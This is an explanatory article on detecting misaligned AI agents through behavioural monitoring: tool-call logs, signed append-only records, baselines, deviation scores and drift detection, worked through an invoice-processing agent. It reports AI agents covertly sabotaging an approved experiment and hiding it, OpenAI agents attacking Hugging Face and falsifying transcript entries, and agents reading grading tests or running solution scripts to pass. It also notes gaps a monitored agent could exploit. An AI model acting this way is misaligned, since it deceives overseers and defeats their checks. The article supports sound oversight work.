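# Detecting a misaligned AI agent by monitoring its behaviour

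## Agents that work against their operator, and why behaviour is watched

Behavioural monitoring of an AI agent means recording what it does, comparing the record with its normal behaviour, and stepping in when the two differ. Computer-security researchers began to monitor the accounts of human users this way in the 1980s. Security teams are now extending the method to software that reads email, writes code and moves money with little supervision. Such software can harm the organisation that runs it without breaking into anything, because it already has the passwords.

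An agent is a language model that acts through tools, over many steps, on someone's behalf. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task and limits. A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, gives it instructions, tools and memory, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this layer "scaffolding". Each requested action, such as reading a file or sending a payment, is a tool call, and an agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its tool calls and their results in one run. For most useful calls the agent also needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that a mail server or payment system uses to identify a caller and determine what it may do.

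A company might use an agent to process its supplier invoices. This invoice agent reads suppliers' emails, looks up their records and schedules payments. It handles about 200 invoices a day, and an ordinary invoice takes four tool calls: open the email, open the attached invoice, look up the supplier, schedule the payment. That makes about 800 calls a day. The agent may also change a supplier's bank details, but only if the supplier's registered contact requested the change and someone in the accounts department confirmed it. The payment system checks only whether the agent's credentials cover such changes, which they do, so it does not enforce either condition. These agents are hard to supervise mostly because their permissions allow actions the operator does not want.

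### Four explanations for one log entry

Suppose the record shows that the invoice agent changed a supplier's bank details and, an hour later, paid an invoice into the new account. The agent had permission to do both. Four different explanations are possible.

The agent may be misaligned, which means that it pursues aims or uses means its operator does not want, with no outside party directing it. Perhaps payments to this supplier kept bouncing, and the agent, whose instructions stress clearing the queue, took an account number from an old email and marked the change as confirmed. The agent may instead be manipulated, which means that it is intact but something it read has steered it. The usual technique is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions for the agent to follow in material it will read, here the text of an invoice. The agent may also be compromised, which means that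 an outside party controls its credentials, harness or model weights (the numbers inside the model that training has fixed). A thief with the invoice agent's access token could change the bank details without involving the model. Finally, the agent may have made a mistake, such as updating the wrong one of two suppliers with nearly the same name.

The line between misalignment and error is the least clear of these. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gave NIST everyday cases close to that line. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, and the agent deletes both sets when the user meant only the overlap. An agent without access to email finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters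 it is allowed to read. The first case looks like a misunderstanding. The other two fit the definition of misalignment given above because the agent used means nobody had meant to authorise, though neither involves malice. As Anthropic points out, whether a workaround is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent does not have.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, distinguish ordinary mistakes from cases where the model understood that it was in conflict with the operator and went ahead anyway. They judge this by what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in nearby runs. They also treat harmful compliance, where an agent carries out a user's harmful request, as a separate category. An agent that helps its operator commit fraud is a serious problem, but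 it is not working against the operator, and a monitor run by that operator is unlikely to solve the problem.

Published sources do not distinguish these conditions consistently, and the word "compromised" causes the most confusion. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, uses "rogue agents" for agents that an attacker has subverted, but its "privilege compromise" includes an agent that merely received too many access rights through a configuration mistake. Sharif's *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (2026), an individual proposal for a common monitoring format that has no standing as a standard, lists "insider-style" misbehaviour among the threats. Yet every cause it lists, from prompt injection to a tampered software component, lies outside the agent, so it leaves out agents that go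 wrong without outside interference. NIST more clearly separates attacks through adversarial data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and "uncompromised" models that nonetheless cause harm, such as by pursuing misaligned objectives.

Organisations build their defences around this vocabulary. Anthropic reviewed NIST's existing security publications and found that they assume either an external attacker or a person who deliberately misuses the system. The standard guide to incident response defines an incident as something done "without lawful authority", and its seven illustrative examples all begin with the words "an attacker". The invoice agent acts with lawful authority, because its operator gave it the right to change bank details. A security team looking for stolen passwords and odd network traffic would find neither.

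An experiment by Lynch and colleagues illustrates how ordinary the record can look. They had models act as research agents in a simulated AI laboratory, where the project lead had overruled the agent's objection to a training experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs, and in another eight it interfered but told the team. In the run that the researchers describe at length, the training job finished and was logged as a success, and the agent posted a routine summary, but the change the team had approved had never taken effect. The agent admitted this only when the project lead asked pointed questions. Ten of the eleven other models never covertly sabotaged the work in a combined 200 runs, and the eleventh, Kimi K2.6, did so once in 20 runs.

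Those rates are a poor guide to how often agents behave this way in real work, because the researchers were searching for failures and had tuned the scenario partly against Gemini itself. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. However, the risk is no longer confined to simulations. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) uses that intrusion to argue for insider-risk controls. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also had incidents that year.

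### A method made for people

In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection that many later systems build on. Such a system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares each new entry in the computer's audit log with the matching profile, updates the profile where necessary, and reports entries that do not fit. The model does not depend on the type of computer, the weakness an intruder exploits or the kind of intrusion. This made the model attractive, because a defender who knows what normal use looks like does not need a list of known attacks.

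The drawback is that an alert comes without an explanation. In *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity*, an early paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Vaccaro names three things an anomaly in the audit record might indicate: an intrusion, a serious human error, or malicious behaviour by a legitimate user. If the user is an agent, these roughly correspond to compromise, error and misalignment, and the list omits only manipulation.

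Commercial products came much later. IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics* places the start of the field in the early 2010s, when organisations saw that defences at the edge of the network could not stop threats that used legitimate accounts. According to Kaspersky's *UEBA (User and Entity Behavior Analytics)*, industry analysts introduced the term "user behaviour analytics" in 2014 and added "entity" a year later to cover devices and applications. *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, a 2018 survey by Sadowski, Litan and colleagues for the research firm Gartner, describes products that built a standard profile of each user or machine, both from its own history and from the behaviour of its peers, and treated departures from either as suspicious.

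Buyers mostly wanted to catch malicious insiders and compromised insiders, who were honest employees whose accounts an attacker had taken over. Sadowski and colleagues noted that products aimed at malicious insiders did not examine service accounts or other nonhuman users. This omission was reasonable in 2018, when service accounts could not have goals of their own. An AI agent is a nonhuman user that can behave like a disloyal employee, so neither kind of product fits it.

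In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider threat as the possibility that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. That definition is broad enough to cover AI agents, but insider-threat programmes, which bring together security staff, personnel departments and lawyers, still deal with people in practice. CISA revised its main guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020, and the new material on AI covers attackers who use it to deceive employees. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that several security executives thought this left out the more urgent problem of agents with broad and lasting permissions. One of them, Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint, already counts agents as insiders, and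 observes that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account.

### Where an agent differs from an employee

The core of the method for monitoring employees also applies to AI agents. Like an employee, an agent works through an account with legitimate access, leaves records in the systems it uses, and has a job that makes some actions expected and others strange. An invoice agent that starts reading personnel files deserves attention for the same reason an accounts clerk would.

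Much of the supporting evidence used to identify malicious insiders is not available for AI agents. Investigators of insiders look for a motive, and Sadowski and colleagues say the better products search performance reviews, email content and social media for one. An agent has no salary, debts, grudge over a missed promotion or working hours. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a column by a security officer at Exabeam, argues that activity at 3 am is a warning sign in an employee but not in an agent, which may also call dozens of services within seconds as part of one normal task. Exabeam sells behaviour analytics and so has an interest in the argument, but it is hard to dispute that rules tuned to human habits would constantly flag an agent that is working normally.

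Speed also makes agents harder to supervise. Sharif estimates that agents generate events at ten to a thousand times the rate of human users, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. The invoice agent is slow, at 800 calls a day, but even then no one will read every call. The agent may schedule fifty more payments before a person notices a wrong one.

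A company that needs more capacity can start ten more invoice agents in a minute, all running the same model with the same instructions. If the model has a tendency its operator would object to, all of them have it. This weakens one of the two standard comparisons, the one with peers, because an agent that behaves exactly like its peers may share their fault. Sadowski and colleagues warned that, among human users, one user or a whole peer group can be bad from the start, so that continuing bad behaviour never stands out from the profile. A fault shared by a group of employees takes a conspiracy or a corrupt department, but it should be expected among copies of one model.

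Agents can also change more suddenly than employees. A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the profile that the security team spent a month building then no longer describes the agent. A sudden change in behaviour may therefore come from a legitimate update, or it may mean that someone has tampered with the agent. Sharif proposes requiring a signed record of every deployment change, so that a shift in behaviour without such a record is suspicious in itself.

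Agents are easier to investigate than employees in some ways. The harness can record every tool call, and many models write out reasoning that a reviewer can examine, though it may not reflect what drove the action. Unlike with an employee, an investigator can also run the agent again on the same invoice in a test environment to see whether it does the same thing, as Lynch and colleagues did with their models. Predictable work is also easier to monitor. Sadowski and colleagues found profiling much more problematic for software developers and privileged users because their work is so irregular. By that measure, the invoice agent is easy to profile, while a coding agent with access to a company's servers is difficult.

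### From the record to the withdrawal of access

Monitoring an agent takes six steps. The operator first records the agent's tool calls and their results, along with any reasoning the model writes out. From this record the operator draws up a behavioural baseline, which describes what the agent normally does. The invoice agent, for example, might make four calls per invoice and only occasionally change bank details. A program then compares new behaviour with the baseline and computes a deviation score, which measures how far the behaviour is from normal. Because unusual behaviour is often harmless and harmful behaviour sometimes looks normal, a person or a second language model judges whether the actions make sense for the task. If they do not, investigators diagnose the cause, because an agent fooled by a forged email needs a different remedy from one whose access token has been stolen.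 Finally, the operator revokes the agent's credentials or permissions so that it can no longer act. In an emergency, revocation comes before diagnosis.

Any program, model or person that examines the record and raises alerts is a monitor, and two numbers describe how well it works. The true positive rate is the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless behaviour that it flags:

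true positive rate = harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases

false positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 harmful calls over some months and the monitor flags 15 of them. The monitor's true positive rate is then 75 per cent. If it also flags one in a hundred harmless calls, its false positive rate is 1 per cent, or about eight false alarms in a day of 800 calls. The operator can usually trade one rate against the other by changing the score at which the monitor raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more harmful calls but wastes more of the reviewers' time on false alarms.

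Either number means little unless the reader knows what counts as a case. If each invoice takes four calls and errors are independent, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1 per cent per call will wrongly flag about 4 per cent of invoices and raise at least one false alarm on close to 100 per cent of days.

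## Recording what an agent does

A monitor can judge only what the operator has recorded. A reviewer who sees only the log entry "bank details updated, 10:42" cannot tell which copy of the invoice agent made the change, what task it was working on or whether the change went through.

### One event, field by field

An event is the record of one action. The harness might log the change of bank details like this:

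```
agent:       invoice-agent-03
acting for:  accounts department
task:        process invoice 20417 from supplier 0832
tool:        update_bank_details
arguments:   supplier 0832, new account ending 4471, confirmed = yes
resource:    payment system, supplier record 0832
result:      accepted; replaced account ending 9016
time:        2026-11-12 10:42:07 UTC
credential:  token P-118
```

The first two fields identify the running copy of the agent and the person, department or other agent on whose authority it acts. A reviewer can compare the action with the task. If the invoice had come from supplier 0823, for example, the event would suggest that the agent had confused two suppliers. The tool and its arguments show what the agent requested, and the resource shows which record the request applied to. The result shows what the payment system did with the request, including whether it completed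 or refused the change, which a reviewer couldn't tell from the other fields.

An exact timestamp lets investigators link an event to, for example, an email the agent had just read and a payment that followed an hour later. The credential field holds the token's identifier, never its secret value, because otherwise anyone who could read the log could use the token.

The agent supplied the entry "confirmed = yes", so it is weak evidence that anyone in the accounts department confirmed the change. The only way to verify this is to check the department's own records.

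### Four places to make the record

The operator can record the agent's actions at four points between the model and the systems it changes. One is the gateway, a service that receives the agent's tool calls and forwards them to the tools.

| Place | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's trajectory | Tool calls, results and written reasoning, in order | What a script does after the agent starts it; anything the agent falsifies |
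| The gateway | Each call sent through it, with arguments and credential | Reasoning; actions that take another route |
| The host and network | Programs started, files opened, computers contacted | The purpose of an action; what a remote system does with a request |
| The systems the agent touches | Changes actually made, by whatever route | The task and reasoning; the agent's activity elsewhere |

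The trajectory is the easiest of these to record, because most harnesses already produce one. It is also the only one that contains the model's reasoning, though this may not be readable because some model providers return it in encrypted form.

Trajectories can also be poor evidence. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so METR had to reconstruct when each action happened, and it could check its method against exact times for only 20 tool calls. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. At least 96 contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript did not match what had run. All the falsifications METR found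 were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. However, METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR received, or OpenAI had not found the cases METR did.

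A gateway is harder to tamper with because it runs outside the agent's environment. If the gateway also holds the credentials and adds them to each call, the agent cannot reach the payment system without leaving an entry in its log. The gateway is less useful for a coding agent, which may work for hours on its own machine without calling an outside service.

The systems an agent touches have the best record of what changed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's security records first revealed an intrusion by AI agents, and that staff then used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff also needed agent logs from an outside machine to reconstruct the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of recovering these logs from the machine the agents had used to launch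 the attack, which had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster.

A record can also be missing because somebody switched off logging by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped a safety filter from blocking or logging messages. The gap lasted until April 2026. The setting affected chats, not agent runs, but an operator could make the same mistake with an agent if one setting controls both a safeguard and its log.

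### Watching from outside the agent

A trajectory has one entry for each action, however much the action does. If the agent runs a script, the entry contains the command and whatever the script prints, but not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records this activity. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to start another program, open a file or connect to a network. The recording covers every process the agent starts and does not rely on the agent's account. In one run, an agent wrote a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The trajectory contained one action, while AgentSpy recorded 35 connections.

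AgentSpy reduces each run to three lists, of commands run, files read or written, and hosts contacted, with a count for each item. To compare two runs, it turns the counts into shares and calculates for each list

similarity = Σ min(p, q) ÷ Σ max(p, q)

where p and q are an item's shares in the first and second run. Suppose the first run contacts Crossref ten times and another database twice, which gives shares of 5/6 and 1/6. A run with 20 and 4 contacts has the same shares, so the similarity is 1. A run that contacts each database six times has shares of 1/2 and 1/2, and the similarity falls to (1/2 + 1/6) ÷ (5/6 + 1/2) = 0.5. The overall figure is the average over the three lists.

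Three models each attempted 77 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark three times. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, runs of the same task were more alike than sets that included runs of another task. This test was fairly easy because each task was paired with the one whose written guidance differed most from its own. It would be much harder to tell an honest run from a dishonest run of the same task.

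The records were more revealing when the agents had apparently done well. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test, so an operator who checked only the results would have noticed nothing wrong. Two of the researchers read the AgentSpy reports for these combinations and found activity unrelated to the task in 16, most often unrequested network access. In six, all with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent had read the test files used to grade its work. In two, it ran the benchmark's own solution script instead of working out the answer.

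Bühler and colleagues also tested whether fixed rules could catch attacks in these records. The rules covered reading secrets, changing files outside the workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting unlisted hosts. The attacks came through tampered skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They tested five kinds of attack and ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it.

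The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and the rules flagged 14 of those, a true positive rate of 78 per cent. In all four misses, the script changed a setting inside the agent's permitted workspace that would do harm only later. The rules raised no alerts in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because a monitor with a rate of 9 per cent would raise no alerts in 32 harmless runs about one time in twenty. For an agent that handles 200 invoices a day, that rate would mean 18 false alerts daily if each invoice counted as a run. The test involved manipulated agents rather than misaligned ones, although rules of this kind depend only on what the agent does, not on why.

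The recording did not measurably slow the agents. With ten runs per condition, however, the researchers could have detected only a large slowdown.

AgentSpy would add little for the invoice agent, which works on remote services. The agent's system calls would show a connection to the payment system whether or not the payment was honest, so the gateway and the payment system's own log are more useful. For an agent that runs code, the host is the better place to monitor. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been adding host-level sensors across its research environment to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain privileges.

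### One identity for each agent

If the company starts ten more invoice agents and gives all eleven the same token, the payment system's log can't show which of the eleven changed the bank details. A baseline built from the token's activity would combine the behaviour of all eleven, and withdrawing the token would stop them all. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential in this way before the attack on Hugging Face.

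An agent that uses a person's account causes a similar problem. Bühler and colleagues point out that agents on a user's machine typically run with that user's privileges. If the invoice agent used a clerk's login, the log would show every change under the clerk's name, so an investigator could not tell the clerk's work from the agent's.

The operator can avoid both problems by giving each running copy its own credential and recording separately whom it acts for. When agents start other agents, the record must also link each new agent to its parent. Sharif's proposed monitoring format, AEBA, requires the parent to sign an event for each agent it starts and does not allow the new agent wider permissions than its parent has.

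Even when an agent has its own identity, someone else can act under it. A thief who uses the token of invoice-agent-03 will appear in the payment system's log as invoice-agent-03. Recording which machine each call came from helps, because a thief may use the token from a machine the agent has never used.

### Logs the agent cannot rewrite

An agent with enough access can change its own record. The usual protection is to have software outside the agent sign each event and immediately send it to a separate, append-only store, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. Neither the agent nor the machine it runs on should have credentials that can alter the store.

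AEBA is one detailed design for such a log. Every event has ten mandatory fields: the format version, a unique event ID, the agent's ID, the ID of the host that runs it, the time, a sequence number, a fingerprint of the previous event, the event type, a category and a payload. The eight categories include tool calls, payments, delegation to other agents and changes of deployment. The payload holds the details, which in Sharif's example of a payment are the tool's name, its arguments, how long the call took and whether it was allowed. The format has no mandatory field for the task or the person the agent acts for, so an operator who wants to record these has to add them to the payload.

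The signature covers a short line of text. For the change of bank details, it might be

```
1794480127 5210 invoice-agent-03 host-2 9c41…
```

The line contains the time in seconds since the start of 1970, the event's sequence number, the agent, the host and a hash of the whole event. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. The signer signs the line with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the event came from the holder of the private key and has not changed since. Sharif requires the program that collects events to reject any without a valid signature.

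The fingerprint of the previous event links the log into a chain:

fingerprint in event n = SHA-256(signed line of event n − 1)

Each event stores a fingerprint of the previous event, computed with SHA-256, a standard hash function. If someone alters event 5,209, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in event 5,210. Deleting event 5,209 also causes a mismatch, and it leaves a gap in the sequence numbers.

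The chain can't stop someone who holds the signing key from rewriting the log from any point and signing it again, and deleting the newest events leaves no gap, so the separate store is needed. The chain also can't reveal an action that the host never recorded, but comparing logs from different places can. For example, if the payment system lists 203 payments in a day and the agent's log contains 202, someone should look for the missing one.

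AEBA also leaves open whether the host signs events or forwards events that the agent has signed itself. In the second case, a misaligned agent could sign a false event, and the signature would still be valid. An operator worried about misalignment should keep the signing key with the host, where the agent can't access it.

Sharif, of CyberSecAI Ltd, submitted AEBA as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, and seeks only "informational" status for it. The version of 26 August 2026 uses the same event schema as the first, dated 15 April, and expires on 27 February 2027. The draft also proposes formats for baselines, alerts and revocation signals, but reports no tests of any of them.

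### Cost, retention and private data

Events take little space to store. At two kilobytes each, the invoice agent's 800 daily events would take up 1.6 megabytes, and a year's worth less than 600 megabytes. Trajectories that include every email and invoice take far more space. System calls are very numerous, and Bühler and colleagues left out frequent ones that did not refer to a file, program or host, partly to keep the logs manageable.

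Analysing a record of what agents did can cost much more than storing it. In a six-day investigation, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although METR also used the access to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Few companies could afford to examine routine work so closely, so most of the record will get only a cheap automatic check unless something goes wrong.

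Investigators may need records long after the event. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs for unauthorised internet access, and a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found an incident that this review had missed. Goryachev (2026) reports that the incident involved a version of Claude from January 2026, and the finding became public only around September. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days might well have lost the evidence.

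Keeping logs for longer also exposes more private data if they leak. The invoice agent's full record would contain suppliers' names, bank accounts, prices and correspondence. Sharif calls for encrypting the logs, limiting how long they are kept and who may read them, and replacing names with hashed identifiers where investigators only need to see that two events concern the same party. The hashing needs a secret key, because there are few enough possible bank account numbers that someone could otherwise hash them all and look for a match. Hashing also removes details that a reviewer may need. For example, a reviewer could tell from hashed account numbers that two suppliers suddenly share an account, but would need the original email to check whether the supplier asked for the change.

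Privacy law may also require a company to erase someone's data, which conflicts with a log that nobody can alter. Sharif accepts that erasure may partly break the signed chain. An operator can reduce the damage by keeping emails and invoices in a separate encrypted store and putting only their keyed fingerprints in the event log. Deleting a document's encryption key then makes it unreadable without breaking the signed chain.

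## Describing an agent's normal behaviour

A security team needs a behavioural baseline, as well as a complete log, to tell whether 64 supplier records in an hour is a lot for the invoice agent to read.

### What a baseline contains

A baseline usually covers which tools an agent uses and how often, the order in which it calls them, which resources it accesses, how much data or money it moves, and where the data or money goes. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. For example, an invoice agent might start opening personnel files while making as many calls an hour as before, or it might pay the usual number of invoices but send the money to new accounts.

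The AEBA draft by Sharif has a minimum set of measures: events per minute, the mix of event categories, the number of distinct tools, the cost per task, any regular working hours, and how concentrated payments are among recipients. For the last of these, Sharif suggests the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the recipients' shares:

H = Σ sᵢ²

If the invoice agent pays 200 suppliers equal amounts, H is 200 × 0.005² = 0.005. If half the money starts going to one account, H rises to about 0.25. A single diverted payment would barely change H, so the operator also needs a list of accounts the agent has paid before. AEBA's minimum set doesn't measure the order of calls or which records an agent reads.

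Microsoft already sells a simpler version, Entra ID Protection, which builds a baseline for each agent and flags access to unfamiliar resources and spikes in sign-ins. All its agent detections run offline, so an alert comes after the activity. A sign-in record also doesn't show what the agent then did inside the payment system.

### A baseline for the invoice agent

Suppose the company has logged 20 working days. The agent gets through its 200 or so daily invoices in five hours and looks up one supplier record for each, so it reads 40 records an hour on average. The hourly figures have a standard deviation of 6, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. An hour with 64 reads is four standard deviations out:

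(64 − 40) ÷ 6 = 4

That is very unusual for this agent, but it may be harmless, because more invoices arrive at the end of the month. Dividing the number of records by the number of invoices helps to show whether the workload explains it. If the agent read 64 records for 64 invoices, it read one per invoice, as usual. But if it had only 40 invoices, it opened 24 records that it had no obvious reason to open.

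To describe the order of calls, the table below shows how often each call followed another during the 20 days. The agent opened 4,040 emails in that time. "Ask accounts" is a message to the accounts department to query an invoice or confirm a change of bank details.

| After this call | Open email | Open invoice | Look up supplier | Ask accounts | Schedule payment | Update bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
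| Open email | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Open invoice | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Look up supplier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| Ask accounts | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 25% |
| Schedule payment | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Update bank details | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agent changed bank details 30 times, always after asking the accounts department. An agent that looked up a supplier and changed its details without asking anyone would stand out, but one that asked and then ignored the answer would match the table perfectly. Even a step that never followed any of the 4,040 look-ups could have a true rate as high as about 0.07 per cent, or three a month.

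Agents that do more varied work have much less regular tables. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, classified 3,015 steps from 347 runs of a general-purpose agent as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. After executing, the agent executed again 68.0 per cent of the time and verified its work 2.1 per cent of the time. After planning, it explored 56.8 per cent of the time. A table this coarse might show a broad change in how the agent works, but probably not a single bad payment. Deng froze the agent's prompt for the eight days of recording, but the table still averages two conditions, because some runs came before the introduction of a program that sends the agent corrective messages and others came after.

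### History, tasks, peers and written rules

The invoice agent's baseline is its own past behaviour, which works well for detecting sudden changes, such as when a thief starts using the agent's token. An agent that does several jobs needs a separate baseline for each, because averaging its behaviour across invoice processing and an annual audit would describe neither job. Bühler and colleagues' comparisons of runs suggest that separate baselines are feasible, at least for tasks that differ widely.

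A peer-group baseline compares an agent with others in the same role. Sharif requires a recognised authority to sign the list of members, so that an agent can't claim to belong to a group with looser standards. Operators should also examine the group's total activity, because a fleet can behave abnormally even when every agent in it looks normal, as *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns. For example, eleven invoice agents might each average 40 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 6. If each reads 46 in an hour, each is only one standard deviation above its mean, but the group's total is 506 instead of 440. If the agents' hourly figures vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 6 × √11, or about 20, so the total is more than three standard deviations above its mean.

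The operator can also write down the permitted behaviour in advance, which requires no history. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) divides such a contract into five parts. For a change of bank details, they might be:

- **Context:** the agent acts for the accounts department and can reach its confirmation records.
- **Input:** an email from the supplier's registered contact asking for the change.
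- **Acceptable outcomes:** the agent makes the change after confirmation, refuses it, or passes it to a person.
- **Verdict:** a program compares the agent's log with the accounts department's records.
- **Limits:** one change per request, and no payment to the new account on the same day.

The contract doesn't prescribe a fixed sequence of calls, so the agent can take any route to an acceptable outcome. Limits that change often can go in a separate file with its own version number. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the agent's owner also sign each version of its rules, which would expose any unauthorised edit.

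A program can check some rules after every call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) splits each contract into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. In a refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. This helps diagnosis because a wrong refund caused by bad authorisation data is not the agent's fault. Other limits are simpler, such as the four named tools and $0.50 budget given to one agent in a travel-planning system in an example from *MAS-Lab* (2026).

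### New and short-lived agents

A new agent has no history to compare with, which is known as the cold-start problem. After one day, the invoice agent has produced five hourly figures. A standard deviation estimated from five figures is typically wrong by about 35 per cent, so the true value of 6 could easily be estimated as 4 or 8. An hour with 64 reads would then seem to be six standard deviations from the mean if the estimate were 4, but only three if it were 8. After 100 hours, the typical error falls to about 7 per cent.

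*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for supervising agents. The framework uses a baseline from agents with similar goals, if there are any. Otherwise it starts with conservative thresholds and refines them as data accumulate.

The operator can also build a history before the agent gets live credentials, by running it on last year's invoices. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, requires at least 500 test runs for agents in the highest risk tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest. The runs must include edge cases and hostile inputs. The proposal's baseline describes the model's written reasoning, converted into lists of numbers, but the same sampling rules could apply to actions. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the method only on artificial data. Even on this data, a threshold that did not account for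 the difference in size between a 500-run baseline and a 100-run sample of recent work flagged unchanged agents about 90 per cent of the time.

Test runs may also be unrepresentative of an agent's normal behaviour if the agent suspects it is being tested, as Gemini often appeared to in the sabotage experiment by Lynch and colleagues.

Some agents never build up a history, because the harness starts them for one job and shuts them down minutes later. An agent that handles a single invoice makes four calls, too few for a meaningful hourly rate. So the operator has to pool runs by agents with the same model, prompt, tools and role, and compare each new run with the pool. Sharif's signed lists name every member of a peer group by its ID, which would be awkward for such short-lived agents. A rule that admits any agent with an approved configuration would be easier to maintain.

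### Changed tasks and MI9

Suppose the accounts department asks the invoice agent to audit every supplier's record. The agent starts reading 300 records an hour and, judged by its usual baseline, appears to be stealing the supplier list. MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal, so this rate would be a deviation under the goal "process invoices" but perhaps normal under "audit supplier records". MI9 raises a warning when an agent's behaviour changes while its goal stays the same. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a compliance agent starts raising fewer alerts although its goal is still to monitor trading thresholds.

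An agent could get around this by declaring a new goal. MI9 therefore adopts a new baseline only if the declaration fits both the agent's behaviour and outside evidence, and it keeps watching for manipulation of the goal. For the audit, the evidence might be a request logged by the accounts department, and the behaviour would fit if the agent read records and scheduled no payments. Wang and colleagues do not specify how much evidence is enough. Taking the goal directly from the system that assigns the work would be safer, because the agent could not choose which baseline applies.

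Their evaluation provides little evidence about whether the method works. They report that MI9 detected 99.81 per cent of violations across 1,033 scenarios, but language models wrote the scenarios, the agents' records and the monitoring logs, and then scored the results. Most of the harmful scenarios were attacks such as prompt injection, and only four involved an insider threat. The reported false positive rate of 0.0121 per cent is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless behaviour that MI9 flagged. Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9's six components together and never tested the drift detector separately.

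### Model and prompt updates

An update can change an agent's behaviour while its task stays the same. The operator may not know about the update, because providers can update a hosted model without changing the address that customers use (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

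Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent whenever its model version changes, discard the baseline and build a new one before the agent resumes work. They treat any edit to the prompt the same way, and check for edits at every run by comparing the prompt's hash with that of the approved version. However, a company that suspends its only invoice agent stops paying its suppliers. If the provider still offers the old version, the company can keep using it while testing the new one. The operator should also regularly rerun a fixed set of test cases, because a provider can update a model without changing its version name.

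*RADE* (2026) offers a simple statistic for comparing two versions:

D = requests on which the versions choose different outcomes ÷ all test requests

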